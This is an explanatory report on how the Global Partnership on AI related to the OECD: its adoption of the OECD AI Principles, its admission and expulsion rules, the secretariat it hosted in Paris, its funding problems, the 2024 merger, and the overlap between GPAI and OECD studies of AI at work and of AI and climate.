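# The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD: Shared Principles, Secretariat and Overlapping Work

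## Choosing a common text: GPAI's commitment to the OECD AI Principles

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings together governments and outside experts to work on the responsible development and use of AI. Fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020 as a body separate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. But the two were never fully separate. GPAI's members committed to AI principles that the OECD had adopted a year earlier, GPAI's secretariat was based at the OECD, and the OECD ran its own online platform and expert network on many of the same subjects. In July 2024 the two merged their AI work and kept the GPAI name.

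A partnership of like-minded countries needs some test of like-mindedness. The founders had to decide which text to use for it.

### The OECD's ten principles

The text they chose, the OECD AI Principles, comes from the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD's governing council adopted at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. A Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. But a government that accepts a Recommendation makes a political commitment, and the other governments expect it to do its best to carry the text out. Countries outside the OECD may also accept it, and any country that has formally done so, OECD member or not, is called an "adherent". There were 42 at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019): the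 OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

The drafting took about a year. In May 2018 an OECD committee agreed to convene an expert group. More than fifty people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee approved a draft Recommendation in March.

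Five of the ten principles concern values and apply mainly to the people and organisations that build, deploy or run AI systems. These actors should pursue inclusive growth and well-being; respect human rights, democratic values and fairness; disclose enough for people to understand and challenge outcomes that affect them; keep their systems robust, secure and safe; and be accountable for how the systems work. The other five recommend that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and infrastructure that AI depends on, set policies that let systems move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for the change, and cooperate internationally.

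The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last, and the wording is general. Four of the five value principles require only what suits the context and the state of the art. A government can easily accept such a text, and other governments will find it hard to prove a breach. In February 2020, the OECD opened the OECD.AI Policy Observatory (the Observatory), an online platform for AI policies, data and tools, to help governments put the principles into practice.

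### From a panel to a partnership

GPAI started as a Franco-Canadian project. The two governments issued a joint statement on AI in June 2018, and their work to carry it out culminated in GPAI's launch two years later, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. In December 2018 they announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. They planned to set up the new panel through the G7, the group of seven large advanced democracies, whose presidency Canada held in 2018 and France in 2019.

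Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, spoke of GPAI as a way of "addressing some of the ethical concerns we will face in this area", as *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported in WIRED. Supporters hoped it would help governments catch up with the technology and perhaps agree to limit some uses, such as systems for controlling citizens. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, argued for such limits with China in mind, saying that western countries needed common rules if they did not want AI that polices the population.

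*A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a retrospective from the Washington think tank Brookings, adds motives that the ministers did not state publicly. Canada had leading AI researchers and a cluster of companies and laboratories in Montreal, in politically important Quebec, while the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted influence abroad and had a growing start-up sector at home. On this account, the two governments envisioned an independent institution that they would lead, and saw it as a check on the free-market American approach. At the 2019 G7 summit, France still gave the new body a long-term role in proposing guidelines for AI development. If that plan had held, the body might well have written its own principles.

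The United States would not join, although by January 2020 the other six G7 governments supported the group and their officials were meeting every two weeks. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed", and that it would be unethical to hold AI back to the point where nobody wanted to use it. Parker also expected the group to duplicate the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles. More than 40 countries, including the United States, had backed those principles, and Parker did not consider them too restrictive. France and Canada answered that the OECD would partly support the new body, whose work would complement the OECD's own.

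Parker had, in effect, named a text that the US government could accept. Four months later the government changed its position. The United States took part when the G7's technology ministers launched the partnership at a virtual meeting on 28 May 2020, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave the Associated Press two reasons. He said that shared democratic principles were needed as a counterweight to China's record of "twisting technology" against civil liberties. He also cited a change in the group's scope, saying in the Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel* that American negotiators had worked hard to make clear it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an excerpt from an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* the day before, contrasted American uses of AI against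 the coronavirus with China's reported use of it to punish critics, and presented the partnership as a chance for democracies to steer the technology.

Brookings reports that the United States itself suggested the OECD principles as GPAI's foundation. Nobody else attributes the idea to the Americans, though Parker's remarks in January fit it well. The Brookings chronology needs some care, because it puts the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, in 2017 and 2018. It also says the name changed from "panel" to "partnership" as a result of US membership, because the Trump administration disliked the resemblance to the IPCC's name. But Simonite was already using the new name in January 2020, when the United States was still outside, so US membership cannot have caused the change, though the other governments may have made it to bring the Americans in.

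The OECD text already had broad support among GPAI's fifteen founders. Twelve had endorsed it as OECD members. India and the European Union belonged to the G20, whose leaders had welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation in June 2019, and Singapore, the remaining founder, later became an adherent. Writing a new text would have reopened the argument that had kept the United States out. It would also have conflicted with GPAI's recent promise not to set standards. GPAI's rules later limited it to applying AI and implementing the principles, and excluded work on high-level norms and policy.

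The price was that GPAI's members had built their partnership on a document that another organisation could rewrite.

### How the commitment worked

On 15 June 2020 the founders (the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia) published GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In it they promised to support AI that respects human rights, basic freedoms and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". That clause is the statement's only commitment to the Recommendation. The founders did not say how later applicants would make the same commitment, or what would happen to a member that ignored it.

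GPAI's terms of reference set the rules for admission. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), in the first years a minister or ambassador signed a letter of intent, and the applicant confirmed that it endorsed the values in the OECD Recommendation. It could do this either as an adherent to the Recommendation or by endorsing the principles in Annex A to the terms of reference, which copied the OECD's ten principles word for word. The second option let a country accept the principles without adhering to an OECD instrument.

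Ministers revised the terms in Tokyo in November 2022. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) keeps both routes and includes two further criteria. Applicants had to take a proactive role, at home and abroad, in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights". GPAI also considered the level of AI expertise in the applicant's region, allowing for differences between regions.

The larger change was in who assessed applicants. In 2021 the Steering Committee assessed them and made a recommendation to the Council, the body of member governments, which decided by a two-thirds majority. The committee had five government representatives and six non-government ones, so the non-government members held a majority. From 2022 the Executive Council, made up only of one representative from each member government, assessed applicants, and the Steering Committee could only give its views. Ministers made the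 final decision. They voted only if a member objected, in which case a two-thirds majority was enough.

The 2022 terms also contained a procedure for members who strayed:

1. The Steering Committee or the Executive Council could open a review, by simple majority, of whether a member was acting consistently with the shared values.
2. GPAI informed the member in writing and invited it to submit information for a written report.
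3. The ministers considered the report. If two thirds of them agreed that the member had not met its commitments, its membership ended.
4. The expelled country could apply again, and had to describe what it had done about the concerns.

The threshold for opening a review was low. By then the Steering Committee had six government and six expert seats, so if every seat was filled, the experts and one government could have put a member state under review. Expulsion was much harder, and it was the only sanction, because the terms expressly ruled out legally binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law. It seems unlikely that the procedure would have led to an expulsion, because the principles are too general for a clear breach and the ministers voting would have been judging a diplomatic partner. All fifteen founders are still members, and Brookings counted 29 members by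 2024, so if the commitment affected which countries belonged, it did so at admission.

### When the OECD rewrote the original

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 its Council replaced the definition of an "AI system", mainly so that the Recommendation would clearly cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. OECD (2024), a report to ministers on the Recommendation's first five years, noted that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the definition. The revision did not affect Annex A, because GPAI had copied only the ten principles into it, not the definitions.

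On 3 May 2024, ministers revised the principles themselves, after the five-year report had found the text fit for purpose overall but in need of updating. They added misinformation and disinformation to the principle on human rights and democratic values. They also asked for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, which the OECD's 2019 text had not done. They added environmental sustainability and misuse, moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and changed three of the ten headings.

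From that day Annex A was a copy of a superseded text. The terms of reference had no clause to update it automatically, and an amendment needed the agreement of two thirds of GPAI's ministers. Nearly eight weeks later, on 26 June 2024, GPAI (2024) sent its ministers a concept note on the merger with the OECD that still described the annex as "drawn verbatim" from the Recommendation, although this was true only of the 2019 version.

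The merger dealt with the problem only for new members. All GPAI and OECD countries entered the merged partnership on an equal footing, whether they had adhered to the Recommendation or only accepted the annex. India, Senegal and Serbia were in the second group, since they belonged to GPAI but were not on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023. India was chairing GPAI at the time of the merger, and Serbia was next in line. At least two of the three had probably still not adhered a year later. The Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number of non-OECD adherents at ten in June 2025. Eight of those were on the 2023 list and another was Saudi Arabia, so at most one of the three could have been among them.

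The difference between the two versions has no legal effect, since neither is binding. But these governments accepted a text with no mention of shutting down harmful systems or of AI-made disinformation, and the concept note contained no request for them to accept the new one.

### Malta and Saudi Arabia at the door

The two countries that joined in February 2026 were the first to do so after the merger, and their admission shows what the present rules changed. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out the current conditions for joining.

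| | 2022 terms of reference | Present conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Common text | Adherence to the Recommendation, or endorsement of the copy in Annex A | Adherence to the Recommendation |
| Record | Proactive role in responsible AI, grounded in human rights | The same |
| Expertise | Level of AI expertise in the applicant's region | The country's own capacity to nominate knowledgeable experts |
| Decision | Ministers, by two thirds if any member objects | Consensus of all members |
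| Cost | Equal share of the secretariat's budget | EUR 20,000 a year |

Membership now costs less than it did before the merger, when members paid EUR 54,000 a year towards the secretariat. The new flat fee applies only to countries that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget. Otherwise, joining is as hard as before or harder. An applicant now writes to the secretariat, which makes an initial examination and may invite a full application. Members see the application as submitted. If none of them objects, the country and the OECD exchange letters.

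Malta had satisfied the first condition long before it applied. It was not among the 42 countries that adhered in May 2019, but it was on the OECD's list by December 2023, when there were 46 adherents. White & Case's *AI Watch* gives the same total for July 2021, so unless one country later left and another replaced it, Malta adhered between May 2019 and July 2021. It could therefore have met the condition on the Principles under both the old rules and the new ones. On 13 February 2026, the economy ministry announced in the Government of Malta's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) that GPAI had accepted the application, and credited the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, the country's technology regulator, with the groundwork.

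The change of rules made it harder for Saudi Arabia to join. It adhered to the Principles in June 2025, about eight months before it became a member. Under the 2022 terms, it could have skipped that step and endorsed Annex A instead, as India, Senegal and Serbia evidently did. It would also have needed only two thirds of the votes, so in a partnership of 44 countries and the EU, it could have joined even if fifteen members had voted against it. Under the consensus rule, one firm objection would have kept it out.

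The condition about human rights is the hardest to check from outside. When the president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority announced Saudi Arabia's accession, the evidence offered was that the country had submitted over 60 policies to the Observatory, the third-highest number in the world, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). That is decent evidence of a proactive role, but it has little bearing on whether the role is "grounded in human rights", because the number of policies doesn't show what they contain or how the state uses AI. The members may have examined the question in private. In its summary of the ministers' meeting of 20 February in New Delhi, GPAI (2026) welcomed both countries as a sign of the partnership's momentum and gave no reasons for admitting either.

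Adhering to the OECD AI Principles does not by itself make a country a GPAI member. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all adhered by the end of 2023, and none of them is among GPAI's 46 member countries. Because Egypt had not joined, Saudi Arabia could call itself the first Arab member.

The rules for removing a member are less clear than those for admitting one. The OECD now requires new members to "meet and sustain" the conditions, so in principle a country could fall short after it has joined. But the 2024 concept note includes no procedure like the old one for reviewing and expelling members. It refers to the OECD's general rules and provides for decisions by consensus. A country could therefore block its own removal unless those rules or a later agreement exclude it from the decision.

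## Running the secretariat: what the OECD hosted and what it did not control

GPAI's founders also needed a secretariat to call the governments' meetings, write the papers and collect the money. They could set up an independent one, let France and Canada run it, or ask the OECD to host it. An independent secretariat would have needed legal status, premises and staff rules before it could hire anyone. France and Canada could have started quickly with their own civil servants, but the other thirteen founders would then have depended on those two governments. The OECD already had a building, a payroll and a team working on AI policy.

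In their joint statement, GPAI's founders placed the secretariat at the OECD in Paris and assigned support for the experts and their projects to two Centres of Expertise, one in Montreal and one in Paris. GPAI later renamed these the Expert Support Centres. The OECD therefore housed the staff who served the governments, while France and Canada kept the institutions closest to the research.

### Why the OECD

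The founders said they placed the secretariat at the OECD because GPAI's technical work and the OECD's policy work would strengthen each other and give governments better evidence. The OECD (2020), announcing the arrangement on the same day, also expected hosting to help it spread its own standards and analysis on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The two sides had not yet finished the hosting agreement, which the OECD expected to settle within days.

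According to Brookings, Canada and France welcomed the legal and administrative convenience of the OECD but had wanted an independent institution. The United States supported the OECD as host. Brookings made the claim about the two founders four years later, in a commentary that favours the merger with the OECD. Still, the structure is consistent with that claim, because France and Canada could have left the experts' support to the OECD as well if they had wanted only a convenient host.

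### Two offices with separate jobs

Under GPAI's 2022 terms of reference, the secretariat served the Council and the Steering Committee. It planned their meetings, drafted documents, kept the official correspondence, ran the election of the next chair and prepared background papers on countries that wanted to join. It also handled GPAI's publicity and coordinated administrative matters across the partnership, "not including any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The Executive Council, not the OECD, gave the secretariat substantive direction.

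The secretariat had no authority to shape the projects, but it still had to follow them closely because it updated the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance on their scope and direction. The Working Party is the committee of government delegates that oversees the OECD's AI policy work.

The Expert Support Centres served GPAI's expert working groups and the Multistakeholder Expert Group, which consisted of all of GPAI's appointed experts. They planned the experts' meetings, helped with projects, signed contracts with outside suppliers and ran the elections for the experts' seats on the Steering Committee. According to GPAI, the Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

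Under the terms, the centres only assisted. Brookings describes a stronger role, in which two countries organised and oversaw all the substantive work and the other members felt that the founders held control. These descriptions can both be true, because the full membership approved the projects while the centres dealt with the experts from week to week and managed most of the project money. Inma Martinez, who chaired the Multistakeholder Expert Group, however, called this decentralised support one of the best elements of GPAI's governance at an Internet Governance Forum session in October 2023, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI*. Martinez spoke for the people the centres helped, while the complaint Brookings reports came from governments.

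The OECD also took part in GPAI as a permanent observer. It could send officials to every GPAI meeting, where they could contribute to the substance of any item but not vote. Other organisations attended only by invitation, which GPAI could withdraw. The ban on substantive work therefore applied to the OECD staff who ran GPAI's secretariat, not to their colleagues who worked on AI policy. For example, an OECD policy analyst could criticise a project in a meeting for which the secretariat could only prepare the papers.

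Hosting probably also affected who could work for GPAI. In June 2024, GPAI was still arranging for nationals of every member country to be eligible for posts in the merged secretariat. This suggests that nationals of some members outside the OECD, such as India, had not been eligible before.

GPAI required every publication to carry a disclaimer stating that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD and that the opinions in the text were not those of the OECD or its members. The precaution made sense because 16 of the OECD's 38 member governments had no vote on GPAI's work, even though GPAI had an office at OECD headquarters. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 29 GPAI members, of which 22 are OECD countries.

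GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) carries the required wording and also describes its contents as the experts' personal opinions, which do not necessarily reflect the views of GPAI or its members either. The experts could write what they thought without any government or organisation having to endorse it.

### One project from proposal to publication

One of GPAI's projects was an online portal where small and medium-sized businesses could look up AI products suited to their problems and find local suppliers. Martinez said in October 2023 that the portal was in beta testing in Singapore, France, Germany and Poland. The working group on innovation and commercialisation, which the Paris centre supported, developed it. The 2022 terms set out the steps that a new project of this kind would go through.

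| Step | Who decided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the year's themes | Ministers, on a proposal from the incoming chair that the Executive Council had approved | All members, through the secretariat's budget |
| Proposing the project | The working group, by a two-thirds majority | France, for the centre's support; the experts gave their time |
| Putting it in the work plan | The Steering Committee, which had to consult the working group about any changes | All members, through the secretariat's budget |
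| Approving the work plan | The Executive Council, by two thirds if any member objected | All members, through the secretariat's budget |
| Doing the work | At least three project leads, whom the working group chose from among the experts | Mainly France and Canada, with gifts of money, staff or computing power from others |
| Taking significant support from an outside partner | Any single member could stop it | The partner |
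| Commenting on the draft | Nobody had a veto; the Steering Committee, the Executive Council and the full expert group all saw it | All members for the governments' side, France and Canada for the experts' side |
| Publishing | The project leads, who all had to approve the text | All members, for the secretariat's publicity work |

GPAI's governments and experts made all the decisions. OECD staff prepared the meetings at which the committees put together and approved the work plan, and OECD observers could speak at them.

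Governments had the most power over a project at the start, when they could refuse it as the work plan came to the Executive Council. Once it was under way, they could only comment on the draft. The experts alone were responsible for the finished text, which ministers could welcome and discuss but had no formal power to change. Outside support was an exception, because even a member that had been outvoted on the project itself could block a large contribution from a company or foundation with a single objection. The rule guarded against a partner buying influence, but it also made outside funding less certain for a partnership that was short of money.

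### Equal shares and national centres

GPAI's budget problems went back to its founding. According to Brookings, not all the founders had foreseen that the partnership would need regular funding, and to attract members they encouraged the expectation that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. In 2021, GPAI asked members mainly for voluntary contributions to the secretariat, and they could also lend staff. From November 2022, it expected each member to pay an equal share and to commit the money before the year began, unless the Council granted an exception. Contributions were still formally voluntary, and the terms set no penalty for not paying. The procedure for expelling members covered only breaches of the shared values.

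If each of the 29 members had paid EUR 54,000 a year, the secretariat would have received about EUR 1.57 million annually. Actual income may have been lower, since GPAI allowed exceptions.

Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least USD 5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That figure covers a whole institution, while the members' shares paid only for GPAI's secretariat, so the difference should not be read as GPAI's shortfall. France and Canada funded the centres and most of the project work, and the country in the chair paid for the annual summit. GPAI spent very little on its experts. It did not pay them for the six to eight hours a month it asked of them in 2021, and they had to find their own travel money. A fair comparison would also need the centres' budgets, which neither GPAI's concept note on the merger nor Brookings gives.

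Brookings blames the uncertain funding for frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. It does not say how many people left or which office lost the most. But the explanation is plausible, since an office that depends on yearly pledges cannot easily offer long-term jobs.

Other governments could not easily fund the experts' projects, because the centres that managed them belonged to Canada and France and, according to Brookings, it is "nearly impossible" for one government to give money to another. Governments find it much easier to fund an international organisation, but the OECD, which hosted GPAI's secretariat, had no part in running the projects.

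GPAI's 2022 terms provided for a common pool of seed money for projects, which the secretariat would manage under OECD rules so that governments could pay the OECD instead of a foreign centre. But the Executive Council first had to write procedures for the pool. In October 2023, almost a year later, the head of the secretariat, Alan Paic, still described it as something to come, and said that France and Canada had historically provided the basic project budget.

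Members could also contribute through their own national AI institutes, which could lend a project computing power, data or staff. Japan proposed a third support centre, in Tokyo. Yoichi Iida, a senior official at Japan's communications ministry, told the same session that the government was still working out how to fund and staff it. By June 2024 the centre was in place at NICT, Japan's national institute for communications technology. Both arrangements let a country spend its money at home, which avoided the legal obstacle but spread GPAI's work over still more institutions.

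### The hosting agreement runs out

The 2022 terms based the OECD's hosting of the secretariat on an agreement between the OECD and "GPAI Members". The agreement that GPAI described in 2024 was a memorandum of understanding between only Canada, France and the OECD, and it was due to end in December 2023. By then, 29 members depended on the secretariat, but only two of them had signed the memorandum that was its legal basis.

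During 2023 the members negotiated over a new memorandum, but the talks failed. They then supported extending the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, so that they could agree on something more lasting.

GPAI has not publicly explained why the negotiations failed. Its concept note of June 2024 states only that they "did not conclude successfully", and Brookings does not mention them. On 13 December 2023, a few weeks before the original agreement ended, ministers in New Delhi approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). In it they promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" but did not mention the secretariat's future. When ministers met in New Delhi again in July 2024, their declaration (GPAI, 2024) acknowledged the OECD's "continued support" since the partnership began but did not mention the failed talks.

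One possible cause is a disagreement about independence. In October 2023, two months before India took the chair, Kavita Bhatia of India's IT ministry said that India wanted to give GPAI an independent identity and make it the point of contact for AI, as the World Health Organization is for health. That goal would have been hard to reconcile with another long stay at the OECD. But India accepted a much closer tie to the OECD the following year, so it cannot have treated independence as an absolute condition.

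A disagreement over money may also explain what went wrong in 2023. In the 2024 concept note, GPAI pointed out that a merger would make a new memorandum for funding unnecessary and end the cost of "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". GPAI might have made these points because negotiations over who should pay for the secretariat had failed, but it could have made them in favour of any merger, so they are weak evidence about what happened in 2023.

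The members used almost all of the extra time. The Executive Council approved the merger plan on 26 June 2024 and gave ministers until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired, to comment.

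## Dividing the work: where GPAI and the OECD.AI Observatory overlapped

The governments that put GPAI's secretariat inside the OECD left norms and policy analysis to the OECD and gave GPAI the applied projects, including work on putting the principles into practice. GPAI's 2022 terms of reference also excluded national defence from its work.

That settled who would write the next set of principles but left open who would study AI. A GPAI project could assess existing research, carry out new analysis, build a dataset or develop a tool. GPAI's experts could make practical recommendations, and its members wanted the results to inform their policies. The OECD does much the same work when it is not drafting Recommendations. Both bodies also worked on implementing the principles, which the OECD describes as the key priority of its Working Party on AI Governance.

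GPAI's members knew that its work might duplicate the OECD's, a risk Lynne Parker had raised for the US government in January 2020. The 2022 terms required GPAI to invite the OECD into every expert working group so that the experts would know about the OECD's work and not duplicate it. The secretariat had to brief the Working Party and its parent committee, and to keep information moving between GPAI and the OECD's AI initiatives, including the Observatory. The OECD's members could also jointly send one "rapporteur" to observe the Steering Committee.

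These precautions gave the OECD information but no power to act on it, since only GPAI's own committees could drop a project. The terms also protected the OECD's programme from duplication by GPAI, but did not prevent the OECD from starting a study that GPAI already had under way.

### What the Observatory offered

The Observatory was four months old when GPAI launched, and the OECD expected GPAI to use it as a basis for its own analysis. The Observatory already held data and policies from around 60 countries, and by 2024 its policy database covered almost 70. An official drafting a national AI strategy could look up and compare what other governments had done. The site also offered charts of AI trends drawn from live data, and a blog, the AI Wonk, where experts wrote about current issues.

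The OECD soon expanded its work beyond collecting policies. In June 2021 it published a framework for comparing tools that help make AI trustworthy, and the Observatory later added a catalogue of such tools, which the OECD (2024) describes as a central resource for everyone involved in AI. In February 2022 the OECD added a framework for classifying AI systems. It also started to define AI incidents, cases in which AI systems cause harm, and to track them through an incident monitor.

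ONE AI, the OECD's network of experts, advised on much of this work. It grew out of the group that had drafted the OECD AI Principles. Governments nominated members, as did the European Commission and four bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. OECD staff then added people to fill gaps in expertise or balance the regions and sexes. The network was informal and had no decision-making role. OECD staff wrote the reports with its help and committees of government delegates approved them, whereas GPAI's experts published in their own names.

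### Members, experts and subjects

This table shows the overlap side by side, using the working groups that GPAI listed in its June 2024 concept note on the merger.

| | GPAI | OECD | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 15 founders; 29 members by 2024 | 38 members | 12 of the founders; by 2024, every GPAI country except six |
| Experts | Up to three nominees per member, plus people who nominated themselves | Nominees of governments and stakeholder bodies, plus the staff's choices | GPAI had representatives in ONE AI; OECD staff sat in on GPAI's groups |
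| Data | Data governance | AI data and privacy | Close |
| Responsible use | Responsible AI | Risk and accountability; compute and climate | Partial |
| Work | Future of work | No ONE AI group, but a separate research programme | Close |
| Business | Innovation and commercialisation | No ONE AI group, but policy analysis on diffusion and productivity | Partial |
| Other | None | AI index; AI futures; AI incidents | None |

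According to the OECD, the six GPAI countries outside the OECD were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. GPAI gave them a vote that they did not have at the OECD. For the other 22 countries, it was a second place to discuss many of the same subjects, often with the same officials.

Comparing only the two networks would understate the overlap, because the OECD studied AI and work outside ONE AI. The OECD had hoped that hosting GPAI would help spread its own analysis of subjects including work, diffusion and productivity. These subjects correspond closely to three of GPAI's four working groups.

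It is less clear how many experts belonged to both networks. GPAI could appoint up to six experts for every member government, or 174 by 2024, so a few shared names would be weak evidence of overlapping work, and the networks' outputs are a better test.

### Two studies of AI at work

GPAI's working group on the future of work wanted to know what happens to workers when an employer brings in AI. The group's 34 experts recruited students to interview companies, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021). The questionnaire covered why the company wanted the system, whether workers had helped design it, how people and the system worked together, what ethical questions had come up and what had changed. Five students in Canada, France, Italy and Spain carried out 30 interviews in 2021, expanding the group's catalogue from 54 uses of AI to 84.

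Most of these were trials. The results were often satisfactory, but most companies did not put the system into regular use, and the experts blamed the way work was organised more than the technology. At a nuclear power plant, an application for analysing incidents gave the technician too much to take in. At a dairy company, a system for detecting bacteria made it too complicated to decide who would be responsible for contamination. The group wanted its findings to reach both politicians and companies. Its advice to them included training workers in AI generally instead of in one application, and having an independent ethics committee follow each project.

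In 2020, the OECD started its own programme on AI and work, led and supported by Germany, on nearly the same question as GPAI's. For a 2023 working paper, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, research teams in eight OECD countries interviewed people at manufacturing and finance companies. From nearly 100 case studies, the OECD concluded that AI had so far led employers to reorganise jobs more often than to cut them. Work had become less tedious and physically safer, but some workers said it was also more intense.

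A companion paper, *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023), added surveys of employers and workers in seven countries. Both groups were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions, though they also worried about job losses. Outcomes were better where employers trained and consulted workers. A survey can show how common an experience is, which GPAI could not have learned from its interviews.

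These two efforts come closest to real duplication. Both relied on company case studies to answer the same broad question, and both were useful mainly to the same labour and technology ministries. Both programmes began in 2020 and ran in parallel for years, so the OECD did not copy GPAI. They overlapped even though they were in contact. Stijn Broecke, a co-author of the survey paper, was the OECD's observer in GPAI's working group in 2021, a year before the OECD gathered the data that Broecke describes. Two of the group's three co-chairs worked at a German research institute, Fraunhofer IAO, while Germany was leading the OECD programme.

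GPAI's experts argued that existing work on the ethics of AI in the workplace, including the OECD's, was too high-level, and planned to develop guidance that organisations could apply. That is a fair answer to the charge of duplication for the guidance, but it does little to justify a second set of interviews. Studying countries that the OECD did not cover would have been a better justification. But 74% of the first 54 cases came from Western Europe and North America, and none came from South Asia, Africa or South America, even though India was a founding member of GPAI.

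### A climate report and its sequel

In November 2021, GPAI published *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), a report on what governments should do about AI and climate change. It draws on consultations with a broad range of stakeholders and includes case studies, such as the use of AI to forecast solar power. The lead authors came from two specialist groups, the Centre for AI & Climate and Climate Change AI, and GPAI's experts steered the work. They presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. According to Climate Change AI's announcement, also titled *Climate Change and AI* (2021), the report makes 48 recommendations.

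Many of the recommendations concern policy and seem to go beyond practical help with using AI. Clutton-Brock and colleagues wanted governments to include cloud computing in carbon pricing, to buy AI services only from companies with a net-zero target, and to build climate reporting into AI regulation. They also called for rules on reporting the emissions of AI systems over their whole life, and for common methods of measuring AI's impact. They wrote for local, national and international authorities, inside and outside GPAI.

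A year later, the OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022) took up that question. ("Compute" means the hardware and software that AI runs on.) The OECD wanted to establish how people measured the impacts and what policymakers still could not find out. Its staff and experts reviewed the literature, ran a public survey and interviewed specialists. They separated the direct effects of making, running and disposing of equipment from the indirect effects of using AI, for example in a smart electricity grid.

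They found five gaps: no agreed standards, too little data, no easy way to separate AI from other computing, little research on effects beyond energy use and emissions, and little work on poorer countries. The third gap was a serious obstacle to producing national figures. Google could estimate that machine learning had used about 15% of its energy over three years, but few governments had anything comparable.

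GPAI's experts took part in the study, and the OECD cited their earlier report. Clutton-Brock and Rolnick contributed, as did Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe, who had led GPAI's climate project. Johannes Leon Kirnberger, who had supported the GPAI report, was one of the OECD paper's two lead drafters. Parker, who had expected GPAI to duplicate the OECD's work, was among those who gave input on the paper or reviewed it.

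The OECD paper built on GPAI's report and was partly a joint product. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, goes further, saying that experts from both organisations developed the overview together, and lists it among its own projects. Anyone comparing the two organisations by counting outputs could easily count this one twice. Formally, however, the paper was an OECD document, which an OECD committee approved in September 2022.

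The Observatory also helped GPAI reach readers. Before COP26, the OECD's *A responsible AI strategy for climate action*, a post on the Observatory's blog, presented the preliminary GPAI report. The founders had promised this kind of exchange in 2020. But the two organisations had, oddly, swapped roles, with GPAI's experts writing policy recommendations and the OECD working on the practical problem of measurement.

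### Why the experts were frustrated

Brookings attributes such confusion to a deeper disagreement about GPAI's purpose. In its account, experts joined GPAI expecting to recommend AI policy and help make it internationally. The US government and some large European governments insisted from the outset that policy and norms were the job of officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to provide practical technical tools. The experts became frustrated, GPAI produced few useful outputs, and the OECD "filled the vacuum" with practical products such as its definition of AI, classification scheme, work on incidents and catalogue of tools.

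Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the commentary, had a stake in that comparison. According to his Brookings and OECD profiles, he directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade, oversaw the development of its working party on AI and retired in July 2023. He was also one of four officials who advised on and oversaw the 2022 paper about AI's environmental impacts. He was unusually well placed to assess both organisations, but much of the work he praises came from the directorate he used to run.

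The dates also only partly fit his account. The OECD opened the Observatory before GPAI existed and published its framework for comparing tools in June 2021, a year after GPAI's launch, so it can hardly have waited to see whether GPAI would fail. More likely, the OECD was already moving into practical work, and GPAI's slow start made the results more noticeable. Wyckoff does not count GPAI's outputs or name any that governments found useless, so his remark about a shortage of useful ones is an informed opinion.

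His account of the experts' frustration is better supported. Germany nominated Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, to GPAI's first cohort of experts. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson trace the ban on norms to a demand by the Trump administration. People first took the ban to mean that GPAI could not make binding policy as the EU can. But for at least three years, the Steering Committee read it much more broadly and did not let the experts study AI governance at all.

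The experts also had little contact with the governments they were meant to advise. Backovsky and Bryson write that in most countries, experts heard little from the authorities that had nominated them. GPAI told them to choose their own problems, and the Steering Committee then selected projects without explaining how. At the first two annual meetings the experts mostly sat in the audience, though Japan improved this when it hosted in 2022. Backovsky and Bryson add that some experts thrived and did excellent work.

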